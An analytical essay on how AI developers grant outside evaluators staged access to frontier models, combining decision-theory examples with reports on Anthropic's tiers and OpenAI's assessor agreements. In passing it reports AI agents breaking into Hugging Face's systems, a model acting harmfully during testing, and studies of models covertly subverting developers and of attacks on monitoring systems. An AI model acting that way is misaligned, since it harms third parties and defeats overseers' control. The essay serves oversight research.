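# Staged access to dangerous AI capabilities when developer and auditor hide their attitudes to risk

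## What does each side want, and what does it hide?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help a person do it, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The developer, the company that built the model, usually runs these tests itself. It may also let an outside evaluator, or auditor, examine the model, and the two must then agree on how much access the evaluator gets. One option is to grant access in stages. The evaluator starts with limited access on fixed terms, and the next stage opens only when the parties have met a condition written in advance, called a gate.

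Staged access appeals to both sides because each is taking a risk on a party it doesn't fully know. The developer worries about leaks and about findings it would prefer to keep unpublished. The evaluator worries about missing a danger or putting its name on a review too shallow to be useful. Each side knows how much risk it will accept, but the other can only estimate it.

### What an evaluation is for

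The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders: they can confirm the developer's own tests, probe the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. None of these requires telling the public anything, but public credibility is a further motive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen the private material can publish a conclusion while the developer keeps the evidence private.

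In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) base their definition of an audit on this idea. They define it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". They want access deep enough to assure the auditor and secure enough to reassure the company. These two requirements are in tension, and Brundage and colleagues do not say what happens when no arrangement satisfies both.

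The evaluator wants to avoid false negatives, where a dangerous capability exists but goes undetected. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that an evaluator who sees only the final version of a model, shortly before release, cannot catch dangers that arise while the developer is still training it or already using it in-house. Apollo's companion piece, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), adds that evaluations inside a company "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is moving into this kind of work and so has an interest in deeper access, but that does not affect whether its argument about timing is sound.

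### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three dimensions of access: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose. With white-box access, the evaluator has full access to the internals, and can read and alter the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and see the gradients (which show how training would change each parameter).

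Information means training data, the deployment set-up, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Time matters because an evaluator with a few days can do little beyond basic prompting. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model.

From these dimensions they build three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

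| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and outputs, versions from different points in training, a version without refusals, the model's reasoning, safety filters that the evaluator can switch off | Topics covered in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests, a fairly full account of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
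| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the responses of the safety filters | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Adds the contents of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

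Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they think developers can reach AL2 today. They knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic later began to give METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access in October 2026, and that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

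A developer can be generous on one dimension and strict on another. One that is worried about its design secrets might offer deep model access but little documentation, and one with a release deadline might offer rich documentation to make up for a short test. However, more of one does not always make up for less of another. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire dataset, and a large set of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it.

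### Why access is itself dangerous

AL1 is riskier than its label, "black-box access and minimal information", suggests, because it already includes a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators need this version because a refusal can hide a capability, but a criminal would want it too. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it for help with a cyberattack.

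Trade secrets are at risk in a different way, because they can leak without anyone stealing a file. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities alone, and documents on how a developer selects its training data would be valuable to any competitor. Evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which cites people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI fear this from evaluators who work inside the companies. Another source told Reuters that the material companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the material an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Where it does, even careful sorting cannot give the evaluator the useful material while withholding the sensitive material.

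An evaluation also produces new dangerous knowledge. An evaluator who tests safeguards learns how they fail, and a list of those failures would help an attacker who obtained it. Sometimes the model itself causes the harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model acted harmfully outside the test while the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating it. Here, a "leak" is any escape or misuse of what the evaluator was shown, including all of these cases.

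Reasonable people inside a developer and an evaluator can hold quite different estimates of how likely a leak is. Charnock and colleagues call a leak unlikely and list safeguards that would make it less likely still. Some come from other industries, such as accounts that expire and document rooms on the company's premises. Another, specific to AI, is an interface that lets an evaluator study a model while its parameters stay on the developer's servers. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. But at least one case counts against the view that leaks are unlikely. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated reported unauthorised access to Mythos, a model adept at finding software vulnerabilities, through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. TechRadar's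 *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* cites a Bloomberg report that the intruders relied partly on a person who had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation on behalf of another company. Anthropic said that it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment. This single incident, known partly from an unnamed source, shows that the probability of a leak is not zero but does little to establish what it is.

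### One refusal, several explanations

A developer may refuse a request for white-box access for different reasons. It may believe that a leak is likely. It may think a leak unlikely but ruinous, because its advantage over competitors rests on a few secrets. Or it may hold ordinary views about how likely and how harmful a leak would be, but dislike gambling with large stakes. Economists call this last attitude risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. An evaluator who hears only "no" cannot tell which reason applies, and each has a different remedy: better security if the developer thinks a leak is likely, compensation if it fears a leak would be ruinous, and a smaller gamble if it is risk-averse.

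A running example makes the distinction exact. Full access brings the developer a gain of 1 (in credibility, better safeguards and so on) if nothing leaks and a loss of 9 if something does, and the chance of a leak is 5%. The payoffs are illustrative and don't describe a real company, and the results derived from them are original calculations.

On average, full access is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 to the developer. A risk-neutral developer looks only at this average and accepts. To describe one that does not, economists use a utility function, which converts a payoff x into the weight that the party gives it. A convenient choice is

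u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a

where the number a measures risk aversion. As a approaches 0, u(x) approaches x, and the party is risk-neutral; call this developer bold. The cautious developer has a = 0.2. For the cautious developer the gain of 1 has a weight of about 0.91, while the loss of 9 has a weight of about 25.

Risk aversion can be measured by −u″/u′, the rate at which the utility curve bends relative to its slope. Pratt (1964) proposed this measure in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) write it in this form in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*. Kenneth Arrow worked on the same measure in 1965, according to the research survey *Risk and choice*. For the function above, the measure equals a at every level of wealth, so a alone describes the developer's attitude to risk.

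The developer accepts access if the weighted average of the two outcomes is at least as good as no deal. What a party gets without a deal is its disagreement point, set to 0 here. With a gain b, a loss L and a leak probability p, the condition is

(1 − p) × u(b) + p × u(−L) ≥ 0.

Solving for p gives the highest leak probability that the developer will accept:

p* = (1 − e^(−ab))/(e^(aL) − e^(−ab)).

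The bold developer accepts full access up to a leak chance of b/(b + L), or 10%, and the cautious one up to about 3.5%. At a leak chance of 5%, the bold developer therefore accepts full access and the cautious one refuses it, although they agree on every fact.

A stage with one third of the stake offers a gain of 1/3 and a loss of 3, still with a 5% chance of a leak. The bold developer's limit stays at 10%, because dividing both payoffs by three leaves their ratio unchanged. The cautious developer's limit rises to 7.3%, so it accepts. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a party values exactly as much as a given gamble, measures how much each developer likes or dislikes an offer.

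| Offer | Highest acceptable leak chance: bold | Highest acceptable leak chance: cautious | Certainty equivalent at 5%: bold | Certainty equivalent at 5%: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 10% | 3.5% | +0.50 | −0.39 |
| One third of the stake | 10% | 7.3% | +0.17 | +0.10 |

The gap between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the amount a party would give up to avoid the gamble. For the cautious developer, the premium is 0.89 with full access and 0.065 with a third of the stake. It falls by a factor of nearly fourteen, which is why small stages are so much more acceptable to a party that dislikes risk.

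By the same arithmetic, both developers accept the small stage, so the evaluator can't learn from an acceptance which of them it faces. An offer of full access would have distinguished them, but the cautious developer would have refused it.

Refusals are harder to interpret. A risk-neutral developer would value full access at −0.39, the same as the cautious developer, if it put the chance of a leak at 13.9%, or if it accepted the 5% chance but put its loss at 26.7. The evaluator can't tell these three apart from the refusal alone. If it then makes the smaller offer, the cautious developer accepts, but the two risk-neutral developers still refuse, because a bad bet is still bad for them at a third of the size. A second offer can thus separate risk aversion from the other two explanations, but it cannot separate a pessimistic belief from a large loss. To do that, the evaluator would have to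 vary something else, such as who bears the loss if a leak occurs.

Some of this depends on the convenient assumption that gain and loss shrink in proportion to access, but a helpful-only model is as dangerous in the first stage as in the last. A stage at AL1 is therefore not necessarily a small stake, and a week spent on documents about past tests may be a smaller one. The utility function also gives implausible results at large stakes. With a = 0.2, the cautious developer would reject a coin toss that could lose it 3.5, however large the possible prize, which no sensible company would do. This is a familiar objection to utility functions of this kind, and it makes the exact percentages less reliable than their order.

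A company may be risk-averse even though its shareholders can spread their money over many firms. The people who decide on access cannot spread their careers in the same way, and a company destroyed by a leak has no later gains to offset the loss. Whether these considerations drive access decisions is an empirical question, and a refusal is weak evidence either way, for the reasons given above.

### What the evaluator hides

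An evaluator has a hidden attitude of its own, which shows when it must decide whether to raise an alarm. Say that a false alarm costs it c, in reputation and perhaps in future work, and that a missed danger costs it m. If its evidence puts the probability of danger at q, an alarm carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × c and silence one of q × m. An alarm is the cheaper course once

q ≥ c/(c + m).

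Medical statisticians use this rule for biopsies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula gives the same 20% threshold when c = 1 and m = 4, and a 10% threshold when c = 1 and m = 9.

Risk aversion also lowers the evaluator's threshold for raising the alarm. With c = 1 and m = 4, the threshold falls from 20% to about 15% if the evaluator weighs its losses with the cautious developer's utility function, because that function gives the larger loss more weight. If the evidence puts the danger at 16%, a risk-neutral evaluator with m = 4 stays silent, but a risk-averse one with the same c and m raises the alarm, as does a risk-neutral one with m = 9. A developer who hears the alarm therefore can't tell whether the model is dangerous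 or the evaluator is cautious. Silence is just as ambiguous, because an evaluator that depends on the developer's money has a reason to set c high. Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that reduce this dependence.

Deeper access makes the developer's attitude to risk matter more and the evaluator's matter less. It raises the developer's stake, so bold and cautious developers behave more differently. It also gives evaluators better evidence, and when that evidence puts the probability at 2% or 95%, nearly all of them would reach the same decision, whatever their thresholds. A developer that shows an evaluator less because it fears the evaluator is excitable may therefore get more of the behaviour it fears.

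Besides thresholds, the developer must consider whether the evaluator will honour the terms. The running example has two kinds of evaluator, a trustworthy one that keeps to the agreement and an opportunist that exploits its access when it benefits from doing so. Reuters' sources describe fears of the second kind. A developer that asks for control over publication may be trying to protect its secrets from an opportunist or itself from bad news, and the request looks the same in both cases.

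### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

In game theory, a party's type is a private characteristic that the other side can only estimate. Here, the developer is either bold or cautious, and the evaluator is either trustworthy or opportunistic. Each side starts with a belief about the other's type and updates it after every move it observes, giving more weight to the types that were more likely to make that move.

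Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the two developer types are equally likely, and offers full access at a 5% leak chance. If only the cautious type ever refuses, a refusal shows that the developer is cautious. But developers also refuse for other reasons. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may lack the staff to supervise an evaluation. Suppose, then, that the cautious type always refuses and the bold type refuses one time in five for such reasons. After a refusal, the probability that the developer is cautious is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. If the evaluator instead offers a third of the stake and both types accept, the probability stays at 50%.

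In an equilibrium, each type of each party has a plan, no type would do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs, and the parties' beliefs fit those plans. An equilibrium is separating if different types act differently and so reveal themselves, and pooling if they act alike. In a single round with no other reasons to refuse, the offer of full access separates the developers whenever the leak chance lies between 3.5% and 10%. The bold developer accepts because it would lose 0.50 by refusing, and the cautious one refuses because it would lose 0.39 by accepting. With a third of the stake, the range narrows to between 7.3% and 10%. Both developers accept below the range and refuse above it.

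The evaluator's types pool in the same way. If the first stage contains nothing worth exploiting, an opportunistic evaluator behaves well too, so good conduct at that stage is no evidence that an evaluator is trustworthy.

When the parties expect to meet again, they have a motive that is absent from a single round, because an answer given now also affects the terms offered later. A bold developer may refuse full access to pass for a cautious one if it expects heavier demands once the evaluator knows its type.

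## What stages of access do AI developers grant today?

AI developers released models to the public in stages before they gave auditors access in stages. The essay *Staged release* describes how OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes in 2019, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI used the time between releases to look for problems.

In a staged public release, the developer gives more people access or releases a more capable version at each stage, and learns how people use it. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it can't take them back. Staged access for an auditor gives a few named people a deeper view of the system, usually under a contract and often before the public can use the model. The developer learns how the auditor behaves as well as how the model does. It can decline to open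 the next stage, but the auditor will still know what the last one revealed.

### From approval to redaction at OpenAI

Besides model access, information and time, developers and evaluators bargain over who decides what the evaluator may publish. For tests of unreleased models, OpenAI long kept that decision for itself. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, that evaluators could publish freely about released models but needed its approval to publish anything they had learned before release. It also had the final say over which of their findings appeared in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

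When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) disclosed this restriction in its opening lines, but readers couldn't tell whether it had changed anything.

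The next case involved more access. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

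The researchers had planned to spend two days on site. Reuters reports that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. These visits were stages only in a loose sense, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would lead to a second or third visit. The researchers got more because they could say what was missing, which they could do only after working with the incomplete set. An evaluator that has seen no records has trouble saying which ones it needs.

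The scope did not grow with the number of days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, explains in a post with the same title as the report that the agreement limited the team to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned remedies. The team did not see OpenAI's separate report before it came out. Six days was also a short time for the amount of material. According to Mother Jones, the investigators admitted that the volume had forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

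OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It agreed on the wording of each redaction with the investigators, who stated at the top of the report that nothing important to their conclusions had been left out without mention. METR (2026) acknowledges in the full text that the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after further feedback from OpenAI.

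The statement at the top is good evidence about deletions, since the investigators knew what OpenAI had removed and signed the statement, but it is weaker evidence about emphasis. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI had this influence without needing a contractual right to it, because it would decide on the next invitation.

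The US congressman Greg Casar raised a different objection in a letter to OpenAI. He argued that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the evidence to the public, and he criticised the limited period that they could examine. His first point applies whenever an evaluator sees what the public cannot, because the public then has to trust the evaluator's conclusion. It has more reason to do so if the developer did not choose the evaluator.

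### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026 both companies promised external evaluators more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

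The same month, evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, they ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. A company can retaliate without suing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. An evaluator may therefore soften its report to keep its access, even if it has full legal control of the text.

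In the negotiations that followed, the companies asked for more control than their leaders' promises had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

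These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Reuters saw an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, the company can truthfully say that it doesn't approve the whole text, and the evaluator can fairly complain that the company controls the parts that matter. How much control the clause gives depends on what counts as confidential and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing.

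Anthropic kept a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship with the company. This is the clearest statement by a developer that an evaluator's rights should depend on experience with that evaluator. The reason Anthropic gave covers two problems, since a new evaluator may misread the evidence because it doesn't know the systems, or may turn out to be an opportunist. An approval right lets the developer correct errors before publication and stops an opportunist from publishing secrets in a report, but it doesn't protect secrets that the evaluator's staff remember.

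The companies discussed other measures against that danger. One of Reuters' sources said they were considering having their own employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second measure applied to whole organisations, each exclusive contract would deprive every other developer of one of the few evaluators with the necessary skills. METR reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI within about a month, so any such rule now in force probably applies to individual staff.

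### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced how much access it had granted. Reuters describes a three-tier system, still under development, in which access and publication rights both increase with each tier.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | What a narrowly scoped investigation requires | Anthropic must approve |
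| Second | No evaluator named in the press reports | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | METR | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Similar to the second tier |

An evaluator at the second tier, unlike one at the first, can publish its report without Anthropic's permission. The third tier mainly adds broader access to Anthropic's systems. This order limits the harm if Anthropic misjudges a second-tier evaluator. An unreliable evaluator could publish an unfair report, but it would have less information of value to a competitor than a third-tier evaluator would.

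In the third tier, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic may redact nearly the same categories of information, although CNA's version of the Reuters story mentions only "certain" details of architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of material removed without revealing it.

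Excluding architecture protects what a competitor would most want to copy, but it may also keep METR from testing a safety claim that depends on how the network is built. "Employee-level" therefore means that METR's access is comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, not that it covers everything.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, with outsiders in the building following events as they happen. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, and they keep their jobs after an unwelcome report. The closest evidence on how Anthropic reacts to criticism comes from before the announcement. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that this part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately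 support its conclusion. Anthropic still admitted METR to the highest tier later that year. This is encouraging, but METR is an unusual case. It announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and an evaluator with less money may find it harder to risk displeasing a client.

SecureBio's case shows how an evaluator might move between tiers. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said that it would *consider* expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review. This is a review point, where Anthropic decides at its discretion. With a gate, SecureBio would know in advance what it had to do, such as handle the material without a security breach and deliver on time, and Anthropic would have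 to open the next tier if SecureBio did it. Under the present terms, SecureBio can't be sure whether a harsh review would count against it, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review.

Anthropic's other partnerships are even newer. In September, it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. At the time, the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

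### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The agreements differ so much that they are better treated as four separate deals than as a single level of access. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessment mainly as a check on the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements also cover how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally.

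| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
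| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models | Training runs, for debugging and alignment | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo's agreement is the best documented, because Mowshowitz quotes both parties' announcements at length. Apollo had previously tested individual OpenAI models shortly before release, including a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). In two stages, it will now assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it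 if they did. For the first stage, Apollo receives selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and access to researchers who can explain the context. The quoted announcements include no comparable list for the second stage and no condition for starting it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. So a reader could learn that Apollo considers a claim false and that its reason has been redacted, but be unable to check that reason.

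Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell the assessors unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it on the record. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the information that an outsider is least likely to find in documents.

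Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they discuss anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a routine correction probably wouldn't mind, but one who believes the company is hiding something couldn't discuss it with Apollo unless the company knew about the meeting first. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

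Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it often approves the individual members of assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but readers can check these points against the published terms. Goodfire is less independent for another reason. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and he thinks the engagement looks much like contract work.

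### Is this employee-like access?

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz argues that an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that none of the four assessments does this at OpenAI. A team with excellent access to one training run could still be unable to check this.

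Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused the company of retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly committed to much more. The three have first-hand knowledge of such negotiations, but they are in dispute with OpenAI, so their account of its motives deserves more caution than their account of the terms.

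OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It did not claim that assessors would work as employees do. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

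The critics are right about the promise, because a researcher with approved contacts, a fixed subject and no access to internal messages does not have what an employee has. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It is harder to judge whether the agreements are a reasonable beginning. OpenAI calls them a first phase, but little in the published terms commits it to a next one. The most definite prospect is a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks that Transluce and OpenAI both intend for early 2027, though either could drop it. It would cover more models and give Transluce deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how test results affect release decisions.

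### One evaluator, two developers

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic it has broad access to internal systems and can investigate risks, incidents and practices, while at OpenAI it begins with one training run. This difference doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is the bolder developer, even though the evaluator is the same and the agreements are only a month apart.

METR has done comparable work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so its earlier work does not obviously explain the difference. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. At OpenAI, METR reviewed test methods in October 2025, worked on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation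 and the Hugging Face inquiry, and spent three weeks with a Redwood employee attacking a monitoring system in October 2026. Both companies also took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Public information about METR's security does not distinguish the two companies either. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later probed its public infrastructure. It said it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Both companies could weigh this disclosure, but they may have drawn different conclusions from it or had private experience of METR's conduct.

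In the running example, bold and cautious developers can announce the same terms, so the terms do not reveal a developer's attitude to risk. At a 5% chance of a leak, the bold developer accepts full access, while the cautious one values it at −0.39 and refuses. The cautious developer would accept if good experience with an evaluator lowered its estimate of that chance to 3%, because full access would then be worth +0.12 to it. It would also accept at 5% if it had publicly promised full access and expected to lose 0.50 in reputation by breaking the promise. Its disagreement point would then be −0.50 instead of 0, so refusing would be worse than accepting a gamble it dislikes.

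OpenAI's narrower terms are as ambiguous as an outright refusal, for the same reasons. The company may also expect less benefit from an outside review than Anthropic does, or fear what the review would find. The consequences of breaking a promise are uncertain too, since both chief executives made public commitments but only OpenAI has drawn wide criticism for falling short.

METR's attitude to risk is no easier to infer. It accepted a smaller scope at OpenAI than it had asked for, which might mean it worries little about putting its name to a partial review. But a cautious evaluator could make the same choice if it thought missing a danger in OpenAI's largest training run was the greater risk. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, but cautious and risk-tolerant evaluators both have reason to do that.

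More agreements of this sort would not solve the problem by themselves, because developers and evaluators usually announce only the negotiations that succeed. Outside observers therefore rarely see the offers that a more cautious developer or evaluator turned down.

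## Why start with little access, and how fast should it grow?

Anthropic's tiers rest on the idea of giving a newcomer a little access, then more if it behaves well. But an evaluator that means to exploit its access can also behave well for a while, if it expects the later stages to be worth the wait. Whether a cautious start reveals anything about an evaluator therefore depends on how quickly its access will grow. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in lending, employment and business partnerships.

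### Trust that only conduct can earn

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Anyone can give assurances, so people can show that they are reliable only by what they do. This gives people a reason to build a reputation through good conduct, and some of them a reason to exploit it later.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes two models in Sobel's paper. In one, a player decides how much to lend, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, decides whether to invest the money or default. The loans grow gradually. In the other, an adviser sends information to someone who acts on it, and chance determines how much is at stake each time. Staged access mostly resembles the loan model, because the developer decides how much to show. But an evaluator who works inside a company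 is partly in the adviser's position, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are unplanned. When one happens, the evaluator may suddenly see far more sensitive material than that stage of access was meant to include.

Both partners may also be unsure of each other's type, as in the model in Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999). The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Hua and Watson explain that a good type in this model could cooperate indefinitely if everyone knew its type, while a bad type always betrays in the end. Watson showed that two good types can build lasting cooperation however rare good types are, provided that the stakes start low enough. In Hua and Watson's own model, this result depends on having intermediate stakes. If the only options were full trust or none, cooperation would be impossible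 when the share of good types was small enough.

### Three slices instead of one step

The running example, again using original calculations, shows how much a developer can gain by starting small. The cautious type values full access at −0.39 if it is granted in one step. Suppose the developer instead splits it into three separate slices, each with a third of the original gain of 1 and a third of the possible loss of 9, and the arrangement ends at the first leak. Suppose also that the 5% chance of a leak means that one evaluator in twenty leaks whatever it receives first, and the rest never leak.

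The developer now has a 5% chance of losing 3 and stopping, and a 95% chance of completing all three slices and gaining 1. The cautious developer values this arrangement at +0.70. The bold developer values it at +0.80, up from +0.50.

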